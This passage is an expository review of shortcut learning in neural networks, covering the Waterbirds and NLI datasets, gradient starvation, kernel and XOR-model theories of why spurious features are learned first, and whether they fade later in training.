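# How the influence of shortcut features changes during neural network training

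## What a shortcut is and what its influence on training can mean

A neural network classifier learns its task from labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with the animal they show. A shortcut feature is a cue that correlates with the label in those examples but is not part of the intended task. The core feature is the one that determines the label in the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that seems to classify cows well but fails when the cow is not on grass. Grass was the shortcut feature, and the cow's appearance was the core feature.

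Ordinary testing does not expose the problem. Developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so the cows in the test set also stand on grass, and a rule about grass scores as well as a rule about cows. In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the layout changed. It had learned position, and only a test set in which the cue no longer goes with the same label could reveal that.

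Other names for shortcuts include spurious correlation, confounding and Clever Hans behaviour, the last after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, use the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the spurious correlation. A shortcut feature can therefore be present in the data without being used, or a network can rely on it for a while and then rely on it less. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task. If the task were to recognise a bird's habitat, the water behind a mallard would be the core feature and the mallard the shortcut.

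### Birds on backgrounds and pairs of sentences

In the Waterbirds dataset, a network has to decide whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, they put 95% of the waterbirds in front of an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest, and gave the rest the opposite background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

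According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labeled "waterbird" are really landbirds. A picture of such a bird in a forest counts as a case where the background misleads, although the background matches the bird's true class. A network that correctly classifies the bird as a landbird is therefore marked wrong.

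The other standard example is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers read captions of photographs, without seeing the photographs, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of a false one. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced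 the MNLI corpus, which was collected in much the same way. It has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training, and its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls.

Writing sentences to order on this scale left words in them that hint at the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* are strong signs of a contradiction, and suggested that workers used simple recipes, such as negating the premise, to write quickly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled a contradiction.

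Word overlap works as a cue for entailment. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. The cue can fail, since "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) generated 30,000 pairs from templates for a challenge set called HANS. Every hypothesis in the set consists entirely of words from its premise, but only half are entailed. Some pairs test narrower versions of the cue, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it.

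McCoy and colleagues then tested four models that they had trained on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. All four were almost always right when overlap pointed to the correct answer, but they mostly scored below 10% when it pointed to the wrong one, where chance was 50%. A model that merely found the sentences hard would score near chance. Scoring far below chance requires a consistent rule, and "overlap means entailment" fits the results. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%).

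### Aligned and conflicting examples

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A loss function measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, usually calculated from a small batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

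An example is aligned if the shortcut points to the correct label, as with a gull over the sea, and conflicting if it points to a wrong one, as with a gull in a bamboo forest. The alignment rate $q$ is the share of training examples that are aligned, which is 0.95 for Waterbirds. Most sentence pairs lack full word overlap, so when that is the shortcut, it makes sense to compute $q$ only over the pairs that have it. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MNLI training pairs with full overlap that are labeled entailment and 261 that are not, which gives $q \approx 0.89$. Together these pairs make up about 0.6% of the training set.

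A model can also fit some conflicting examples without relying less on the cue. Of those 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can label these correctly by learning a second shortcut, based on negation, while still using the first.

How much a network uses a cue depends on more than the cue's alignment rate. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In the paper's experiments, networks came to rely more on a less predictive feature if it was available enough. High availability is also the usual explanation for why networks tend to learn shortcuts first.

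### Four meanings of "influence"

The statement that a background influences a network less late in training than early on can mean quite different things. Most often it concerns reliance: how far the network's predictions follow the shortcut. Conflicting examples are what measure it, because on aligned ones the cue and the correct answer coincide. For a task with two labels, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, use

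$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_s(x)\,\mathrm{sgn}(h(x))\big],$$

where $h(x)$ is the network's score and $f_s(x)$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which label the shortcut points to. The average runs over a test distribution with as many conflicting as aligned examples. It equals 1 if the network always follows the shortcut and 0 if it always follows the core feature.

Encoding is how easily the shortcut can be read out of the network's internal representation, which can contain information that its predictions do not use. To measure encoding, Qiu and colleagues keep every layer of the trained network fixed except the last, retrain that layer to predict the shortcut, and compute the same average again.

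Other researchers mean the influence of training examples. An example's share of the gradient is how much of the current weight update comes from it. This share changes constantly, because an example contributes little once the network classifies it correctly and with confidence. An example's counterfactual effect is what would change if the network were trained without it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) uses this definition, and the effect can be measured directly by training twice, with the example and without it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives an example a positive score if removing it should lower the model's confidence in a given prediction, and a negative score if removing it should raise that confidence.

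A very small case shows these quantities moving apart. Take 100 training examples with two possible labels, 95 aligned and 5 conflicting, and a model that sees nothing but the shortcut. It has a single weight $a$. The margin, its score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one, is $+a$ on every aligned example and $-a$ on every conflicting one. Under the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, each example pulls on the weight with strength $1/(1+e^{m})$. Training starts at $a=0$ and comes to rest where the two groups' pulls cancel:

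$$\frac{95}{1+e^{a}} = \frac{5}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a=\ln\frac{95}{5}\approx 2.94.$$

| Quantity | At the start | At rest |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance: probability on the shortcut's label for a conflicting example | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Encoding: accuracy of a probe that reads the cue from the model's input | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient share of the 95 aligned examples | 95% | 50% |
| Effect on $a$ of removing one conflicting example, compared with removing one aligned example | equal in size (first step) | 21 times as large (final value) |

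The model's reliance on the shortcut increases while the gradient share of the aligned examples, the only ones from which it learns the shortcut, falls by almost half. Its encoding of the shortcut does not change. Removing a single conflicting example changes the first step no more than removing an aligned one, but it changes the final weight far more.

Unlike this model, real networks can also learn the core feature, but the growing pull of conflicting examples seems to occur in them too. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked neurons in a network trained on handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. At a high learning rate, a neuron's use of colour rose until one large gradient update reset it. According to the paper, mistakes on conflicting examples presumably caused this update.

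A model can also rely less on a shortcut while encoding it more clearly. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained BERT on MNLI both normally and with several debiasing methods, which use a weak model to capture the shortcut and discourage the main model from depending on it. On the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, ordinary BERT got 38.9% right and one debiased version got 74.0%. They also trained a linear probe to detect full word overlap from BERT's internal representation, and scored it by compression, which is higher when the information is easier to extract. Compression rose from 3.2 for ordinary BERT to 4.9 for the debiased version.

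The ordinary model's HANS score varied a lot over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so the exact size of the gain is unreliable. The direction is more certain, because every debiasing method they tried on MNLI raised both numbers. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) likewise found several biases easier to extract after debiasing on MNLI and SNLI with every method except its own. These results compare finished models. Within single training runs, Qiu and colleagues observed that networks kept the shortcut in their representation even after they had learned the core feature well.

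### The static view and its alternative

Much work on shortcuts measures a bias once and treats the result as a fixed property of the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues divided the NLI test sets into "Easy" examples, which a classifier could label correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "Hard" examples, which it could not. This division stays the same regardless of which model is tested or how long it has trained. That was enough for their purpose of showing that benchmark scores overstated what models could do.

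A similar assumption is common in data attribution, which estimates how training examples change a model's behaviour. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that classical influence functions treat the order of the data as irrelevant, and so treat influence as constant over training. The calculation uses only the final weights, which is reasonable for describing the final model but does not show how an example affected the model earlier in training.

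The alternative is that a shortcut's effect depends on the stage of training. Results on Waterbirds give a reason to take this seriously. Sagawa and colleagues measured test accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handled worst. It was 6.7% after one epoch of standard training and 60.0% after 300 epochs with the same settings. Average accuracy rose much less, from 93.8% to 97.3%. The dataset was the same in both cases, with $q$ at 0.95, so no single number describing it can account for both results.

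It is harder to say what changed inside the network. It may have come to depend less on the background, or it may have learned to recognise the birds while still relying on the background. Memorisation plays some part, since accuracy on the group of training images the network handled worst rose from 7.1% to 100%. A shortcut's influence need not fall with time. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that one kind of small network soon comes to depend entirely on the shortcut, and that the shortcut's weight then keeps growing, but more slowly. *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark for the understanding of grammatical constructions, found biases that suggest the use of heuristics in OLMo-2, an openly released language model. These biases started low, rose, and declined again towards the end of training.

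The question is whether a shortcut's effect on a network stays fixed during training or grows, shrinks or changes form, and which measurements could be used to find out. Most of the direct evidence comes from small image classifiers and language models about the size of BERT, and it is uncertain how well it applies to much larger models.

How a shortcut's influence changes during training determines how much a single diagnostic test can establish. A bad score after one epoch may reflect only temporary reliance on the shortcut. Even if the network scores well at the end, it may have relied on the shortcut for most of its training, or it may still encode the shortcut and could use it again after further training.

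Some debiasing methods assume that a network learns the shortcut before the core feature. *Learning from Failure* (2020) trains one network to be biased by reinforcing its early predictions, and trains a second with extra weight on the examples that are difficult for the first. The method depends on this order because the difficult examples are then the ones where the shortcut conflicts with the label. Qiu and colleagues argue that the learning of the two features is generally not so cleanly separated. They constructed a task in which a network learns both at the same time, and methods of this type can fail completely on it.

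## Theory: why the shortcut is learned first

The one-weight model above could learn only the shortcut. Suppose a model can also learn the core feature, which always points to the correct label. It trains on 100 examples, 90 aligned and 10 conflicting, so $q=0.9$. As before, each example pushes on the weights with strength $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 in an untrained model, where every margin $m$ is 0. The aligned examples push the model towards the shortcut with a total strength of 45, and the conflicting ones push it away with a total strength of 5, for a net push of 40. All 100 examples push the model towards the core feature, with a total strength of 50.

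If the model learns only the shortcut, its loss is lowest when its margin is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log 9\approx 2.2$ on the aligned examples and $-2.2$ on the conflicting ones.

| Quantity | At the start | With the shortcut learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of one aligned example | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Pull of one conflicting example | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Net push towards the shortcut | 45 − 5 = 40 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Push towards the core feature | 45 + 5 = 50 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

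The push towards the core feature has fallen to 36% of its original strength, although the model has learned nothing about that feature yet. In general, an alignment rate of $q$ multiplies the push by $4q(1-q)$. At $q=0.99$ this factor is about 0.04, so the push falls from 50 to about 2. If the model needs a fixed total push to learn the core feature, learning it now takes almost 3 times as long at $q=0.9$ and 25 times as long at $q=0.99$.

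The examples that matter most have also changed, as they did in the one-weight model. The ten conflicting examples now supply half of the push towards the core feature, up from a tenth at the start.

This arithmetic explains why learning the shortcut slows down the core feature, but not why the shortcut is learned first. At the start, the push towards the core feature is larger than the push towards the shortcut (50 against 40), so the core feature would be learned faster if both were equally easy to learn.

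### Simpler features start with larger gradients

In the analysis by Qiu and colleagues, the shortcut is learned first because it is less complex than the core feature. Their inputs are strings of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The shortcut is the product of $s$ of these values, and the core feature is the product of $c$ others, with $s<c$. Such products are called parities. Flipping the sign of any one value in a parity flips the result, so looking at only some of the values doesn't help a network predict it, and parities of many values are very hard to learn.

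Their Lemma 1 concerns the first gradient step in an untrained two-layer network. It compares the gradient on a feature's own inputs with the gradient on irrelevant inputs. In a suitable set of neurons, the difference has the size

$$\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\left|\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}\right| \;\text{ for the shortcut,}\qquad \tfrac12\left|\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}\right| \;\text{ for the core feature.}$$

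At $q=0.9$ the leading factors are 0.4 and 0.5, which are the 40 and 50 from the table divided by the number of examples. The $\xi_k$ are Fourier coefficients of the majority function and shrink quickly as $k$ grows, so the shortcut's advantage from being simpler is about $n^{(c-s)/2}$. With 100 inputs, a shortcut made of two of them ($s=2$) and a core feature made of four ($c=4$), this advantage is roughly a factor of 100, which easily outweighs the shortcut's smaller leading factor of 0.4 against 0.5.

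The shortcut therefore gets the larger gradient when its alignment rate $q$ exceeds a threshold, which is only about 0.505 in this example. If the two features were equally complex, no alignment rate below 1 would be enough.

Lemmas 2 and 3 correspond to the second column of the table. Lemma 2 gives $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ as the best margin for a model given only the shortcut, and Lemma 3 gives the factor $4q(1-q)$ for the gradient towards the core feature. A simpler shortcut does more harm because the network learns it sooner, so the core feature's gradient drops sooner. This agrees with the slowdown in the paper's simulations.

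The lemmas together do not prove how a whole training run proceeds. Lemma 3 assumes that one part of the network has already reached the best shortcut-only predictor while the output of the rest is still close to zero. To argue that training reaches this state, Qiu and colleagues rely on a result about training one layer at a time, which is not how people normally train networks.

### When no conflicting examples are left

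As $q$ approaches 1, the factor $4q(1-q)$ goes to zero. Both features then predict the training labels perfectly, and once a network has learned one of them, little gradient remains for learning the other. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It considers a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction contsains another. Neither feature appears in the other class, so the presence of either one identifies the class. The network learns the more frequent feature first, which removes most of the gradient for the rarer one.

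*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength appear in the same examples. The proof uses a linear approximation of the network and assumes cross-entropy loss, of which the logistic loss is the two-label case.

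It also gives an example in which the data hardly change. A network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, normally learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly makes it possible to separate the groups by horizontal position alone, with a small gap between them. The network then ignores the vertical coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

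*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case. When every feature fully predicted the label, several kinds of network relied only on the simplest one. Scrambling that feature reduced their classification to chance, while scrambling all the others left it perfect. Nothing in the training data favored a complex feature over the simplest one. Even a few examples in which the simplest feature predicts the wrong label would favor a complex one, and the question is then how long the network takes to start relying on it.

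### One network followed from start to finish

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, tracks both features through a single training run, without assuming what the network has learned at the start of each stage. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is positive when the first two values differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third value is the shortcut and matches the label with probability $q$. (The paper uses $\lambda=1-q$, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger correlation.) The other values are noise. The shortcut is linear because the network can read it from one value. XOR is harder because neither of its two values alone gives any information about the label.

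The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative (the ReLU function), and multiplies the result by an output weight $a$. The network's score is the average of the neurons' outputs. Both layers train together from small random weights, with a fresh batch of examples at every step, so memorisation has no effect.

In Phase Ia, each neuron's shortcut weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ comes to have the same sign as $a$. Training pushes this weight in proportion to $a(q-\tfrac12)$, which is towards positive values for neurons that raise the score ($a>0$) and towards negative values for neurons that lower it. About half of the neurons start with the wrong sign, so their shortcut weights shrink to zero and then change sign. This takes only about $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, because the weights start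 out tiny.

**Phase Ib: the shortcut grows exponentially.** Once the signs match, the shortcut weight and the output weight reinforce each other. Up to constant factors,

$$w_{\text{sp}}^{(t+1)}-w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}\;\asymp\;\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(a)\left(|w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}|+\theta\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the size of the initial weights. Each step is proportional to what the neuron has already learned, plus a constant. The core feature's weight $w_{\text{sig}}$ obeys a similar bound:

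$$\big\|w_{\text{sig}}^{(t+1)}-w_{\text{sig}}^{(t)}\big\|\;\lesssim\;\eta\,\big\|w_{\text{sig}}^{(t)}\big\|+\eta\,\theta\,\frac{\log^{C}d}{\sqrt d}.$$

The proportional term is of the same order in both formulas, but the constant term is smaller for the core feature by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms. Nothing is slowing the core feature's growth yet, and the shortcut gets ahead in this phase mostly because its constant term is larger. The core feature's constant term is small because a neuron gets a training signal about XOR only from inputs that put it close to its threshold, where the core feature determines whether it switches on, and early in training few inputs do so.

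The rule of thumb from Qiu and colleagues also gives $\sqrt n$ when $s=1$ and $c=2$, although the formal version of their lemma covers only even $s$ and $c$.

Phase Ib lasts about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps. By the end, the sign of the network's score matches the shortcut on almost every input.

**Phase II: the shortcut slows down and the core feature stalls.** This phase takes up most of the training. The margins are now almost equal and opposite: about $+\bar\gamma$ on aligned examples and $-\bar\gamma$ on conflicting ones, where $\bar\gamma$ is an average of $w_{\text{sp}}^2$ over the neurons. The shortcut weight changes according to

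$$w_{\text{sp}}^{(t+1)}-w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}\;\asymp\;\eta\,w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}\left(q-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right).$$

The bracket is the net push from the 100-example calculation, divided by 100. At $q=0.9$ it equals 0.4 when $\bar\gamma=0$ and reaches zero when $\bar\gamma=\log 9$. Growth towards the core feature shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, so the network learns less about XOR as it gets better at using the shortcut. This is the first stage at which the shortcut suppresses the core feature.

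The main theorem is that, with high probability, after about $\log d/\eta$ steps the network's accuracy is at least $1-d^{-C}$ on aligned inputs, where the shortcut is right, and at most $d^{-C}$ on conflicting inputs, where it is wrong. The network's predictions therefore almost always match the shortcut. For a suitable choice of initial weights, the network has by then seen roughly as many examples as would have been enough to learn XOR without the shortcut, so the failure comes from the shortcut, not from a lack of data or an unsuitable network.

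The theorem requires the share of conflicting examples, $1-q$, to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so it must go to zero as the inputs get longer. This condition matters only in Phase II, where the proof requires the shortcut to keep growing until $\bar\gamma$ is about $\log\log d$. With a fixed $q$, the growth would stop earlier, at $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The Phase I analysis holds for any fixed $q$ above one half.

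The paper thus gives much stronger evidence that the network learns the shortcut first than that it fails to learn the core feature afterwards. Even for extreme correlations, the theorem covers a limited number of steps and does not rule out that the network learns XOR later. Simulations with a fixed $q$ suggest that the network can eventually learn it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also simulate a run with $d=100$, $q=0.9$ and only ten neurons, far from the limit in which the theorem applies. The run goes through the same three phases.

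### Learning speed as a property of the kernel

A different account starts from the geometry of the data. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another:

$$K(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_w f(x),\nabla_w f(x')\big\rangle,$$

where $f$ is the output and $w$ the weights. In extremely wide networks this kernel hardly changes during training. If the loss is the squared error, it is then possible to break learning down into separate directions. Each direction $v_i$ is a pattern of outputs over the training examples, an eigenvector of the kernel, and the remaining error along it is

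$$\langle v_i,\,y-f\rangle=e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\,y\rangle,$$

where $y$ stands for the labels and $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue. A direction with a ten times larger eigenvalue gets learned ten times as fast. When 99% of the error along it has gone, a direction with the smaller eigenvalue still has 63% of its error left.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) argues that shortcuts are directions with large eigenvalues. It analyses a linear network on data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water or waterbirds on land, where the clusters of aligned examples are much larger than the others. Proposition 3.1 shows that directions pointing towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues. For example, if two clusters contain 90% and 10% of the data, their centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, and the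 variance within each cluster is 0.1, then the eigenvalues are $0.1+0.9=1.0$ and $0.1+0.1=0.2$, so the network learns the direction of the large cluster five times as fast.

The same result explains why conflicting examples are hard to learn. If the network represents a landbird on water much like a waterbird on water, the two clusters have almost the same centre, and the direction that separates them has a small eigenvalue.

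According to their Proposition 3.2, the imbalance can outlast training. In the example with two clusters, the trained network gives the directions weights of 0.9 and 0.5. Both weights would be 1 if there were no variance within the clusters, so the large cluster's advantage at the end of training comes from that variance. This part of the argument does not depend on the network being extremely wide.

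Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion for a two-layer ReLU network. They show that the leading directions of an approximate version of its kernel lie close to the leading principal components of the data, the directions in which the inputs vary most. A shortcut that dominates those components, as a large patch of background might, should then be learned early. Their bound on the angle between the two sets of directions is weak when some training examples are very similar. If two images are nearly identical, the bound is informative only if the gap between the leading eigenvalues and the rest is almost half of the sum of all eigenvalues.

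### How available is the background?

Lim and colleagues tested the kernel account on real networks by measuring how well a set of labels lines up with the leading directions of a network's kernel. They call this availability, a term they take from Hermann and colleagues. The shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender.

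The evidence is weaker than it first looks. On Waterbirds, the difference after 1,000 updates with cross-entropy loss was 0.015, and the reported standard deviation over five runs was 0.045. The difference was much clearer on handwritten digits with coloured shapes, at 0.098 with a standard deviation of 0.013. The choice of "shortcut labels" is also partly circular. For the photographs, Lim and colleagues labelled each kind of image with the trained network's majority prediction, so on Waterbirds only waterbirds on water counted as waterbirds. High availability therefore shows that the network's eventual predictions fit its kernel, but not necessarily that the background does.

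They also report a case in which the measure failed. They made the birds 40% smaller and trained a network from scratch. Labels based purely on the background had lower availability than the true labels, yet the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background labels. The network had first classified every bird as a landbird, because most of the training images show landbirds. This class imbalance acted as an even earlier shortcut and hid the background shortcut.

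Pretraining can reverse which of two features is more available to a network. In a task where most cats were dark and most dogs were light, a network that started from random weights relied on colour, which was more available to it than the kind of animal. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many cats and dogs, the kind of animal was more available, and the network relied on that instead. How easy a feature is to learn depends on what the network has already learned, so theories that start from small random weights apply less directly to a pretrained model such as BERT.

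Hermann and colleagues varied availability directly, by making a feature larger in the input. In one set of images, a circle's colour was the shortcut and a square's colour was the core feature. A standard image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was a less reliable guide to the label. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks learn them so readily. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird or removing colour from the background made the networks more accurate on conflicting images.

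Their theory seems to contradict the result for linear networks, because they proved, using the same kind of kernel, that a linear network has no preference for the more available of two features, whereas a ReLU network does. But they assumed that the examples in each class hardly vary, and without variance the imbalance that Lim and colleagues found in the trained network also disappears. The ReLU theorem is more informative about the direction of the preference than about its size, since the preference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The experiments are better evidence that the effect is large. In one of them, the network favored a shortcut that predicted the label 85% of the time over a core feature that predicted it 90% of the time, once the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong.

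### What linearised models leave out

With a fixed kernel and squared error, each direction is learned at its own speed, regardless of the others. Learning the shortcut therefore cannot slow down the core feature, and the drop from 50 to 18 in the table does not occur. The squared error removes this effect. The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* also uses a fixed kernel, but with cross-entropy loss. Under that loss, an example's contribution to the gradient depends on its whole margin, so the features interfere with each other.

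A fixed-kernel model leaves out changes in the network's features. In the XOR model, a neuron that has started to use the shortcut learns it faster and faster because its two layers grow together. With a fixed kernel and squared error, progress in each direction is fastest at the start and then slows. A fixed-kernel model can explain which feature has the advantage, but not the sign alignment of Phase Ia or the exponential growth of Phase Ib.

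Li and colleagues criticise kernel theory for this reason, and use evolutionary game theory instead. In their model, each training example follows one of two strategies, training either a shortcut part or a core part of the network, and a strategy spreads to other examples if it reduces the loss more. The model predicts that training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while the noise from small batches favours the core feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches did reduce the bias towards colour. However, they assume that the two parts already exist and are separate, so their theory does little to explain how the shortcut gets its lead, and they still use kernel theory for that.

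### Simplicity, frequency and the optimiser

These theories use different notions of an easy feature. For Qiu and colleagues, an easy feature combines few inputs; for Hermann and colleagues, it has a strong signal; and for Lim and colleagues, it belongs to a large group of examples. These properties tend to occur together in natural data, so researchers can rarely tell from an experiment on photographs which of them is responsible.

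*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between the average inputs of each class, then covariances, and later more complicated statistics. The XOR model fits this order. Its shortcut shifts the average of one input, while the XOR rule shows up only in how two inputs vary together. But the paper also raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. Frequency cannot explain the XOR model, where the shortcut is learned first even though the core feature is present in every example and predicts the label perfectly, but it could matter a great deal for a cue such as "nobody" in a hypothesis.

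Simplicity also has to be weighed against accuracy. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, made up of a rule plus corrections for the cases the rule gets wrong. At $q=0.9$, the corrections for a shortcut take about 0.47 bits per example. Suppose the core rule takes 500 bits more to describe than the shortcut. With 100 examples, the shortcut gives the shorter total description because its corrections take only 47 bits. With 10,000 examples, they take about 4,700 bits, so the core rule gives the shorter one. In this account, more data can rule out a trivial shortcut. However, the account concerns the size of the dataset and does not by itself explain what is learned first within a training run.

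The order of learning also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of each update across directions. With gradient descent, a two-layer linear network with small initial weights learns the components of the task one at a time, strongest first, and the time before each is learned is inversely proportional to its strength. With the simplified Muon, the network learns them all at once.

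This result applies to training without the noise from small batches. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that this noise restores one-at-a-time learning in Muon, along with the preference for simple solutions. Li and colleagues found that small batches reduced reliance on a shortcut, but they studied ordinary gradient descent and measured how biased the network was, not the order in which it learned. Learning both features at the same time does not necessarily make a network more robust. *To Use or not to Use Muon* cites earlier work suggesting that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features.

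## Theory: when the shortcut fades and when it stays

Theories of what happens after a network learns the shortcut seem to contradict each other. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, describe a linear classifier that aligns with the shortcut only temporarily. Qiu and colleagues argue that a network keeps the shortcut's weights even after it has learned the core feature well. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, the core feature stays suppressed or catches up, depending on how common conflicting examples are. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model for 50,000 epochs on data with a perfectly predictive core feature, and the model still did worse than chance when the shortcut reversed.

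The papers disagree in large part because they measure different things. The rest of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about the loss function and about whether the model sees the same examples more than once.

### A classifier that turns away from the shortcut

In the model of Jain and colleagues, the inputs form two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. The shortcut is the direction from one cluster to the other, called the shift vector. The core feature is another direction, called the teacher, and an input's label depends on which side of the plane perpendicular to the teacher it is on. The shift vector and the teacher are not quite at right angles, so most inputs in one cluster have positive labels and most in the other have negative labels. A classifier can therefore do well just by telling the clusters apart.

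The classifier, or student, is linear and trains with squared loss. It gets a new example at every step, so it cannot memorise anything. When the inputs have very many dimensions, random fluctuations average out and the paper can give exact formulas for the whole of training. They contain two time scales:

$$\tau_{\text{shortcut}}=\frac{1}{\eta(v+\Delta)},\qquad \tau_{\text{core}}=\frac{1}{\eta\,\Delta}.$$

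Here $\eta$ sets the learning rate, $v$ is the squared distance of each cluster's centre from the origin, and $\Delta$ is the variance within a cluster. Time is the number of training examples divided by the input dimension. As in the kernel account, the student learns fastest along directions where the inputs vary most. Their variance is $v + \Delta$ along the shift vector, because the clusters are separated in that direction, and only $\Delta$ in directions perpendicular to it.

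The paper plots a run with $v=16$, $\Delta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$, which gives $1/(0.5\times16.1)\approx0.12$ for the shortcut and $1/(0.5\times0.1)=20$ for the core feature. For inputs with 1,000 dimensions, these values correspond to about 124 and 20,000 examples. The shortcut alone is enough to classify 90% of the examples correctly. The student first points almost exactly along the shift vector, then turns until it is nearly parallel to the teacher.

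Only the student's direction changes in this way. Its overlap with the shift vector, $M$, follows

$$M(t)=M_\infty\left(1-e^{-t/\tau_{\text{shortcut}}}\right)$$

when it starts from zero, so it rises and never falls. With the settings above, it reaches about 0.80 within the first unit of time and stays there. This is because $M$ is also the student's average output in the positive cluster. The labels there are 90% $+1$ and 10% $-1$, so they average 0.8, and squared loss makes the student match that average. Meanwhile, the overlap with the teacher grows from almost nothing to about 1.1. The shortcut makes up a smaller and smaller share of the student's direction, but its absolute size does not change.

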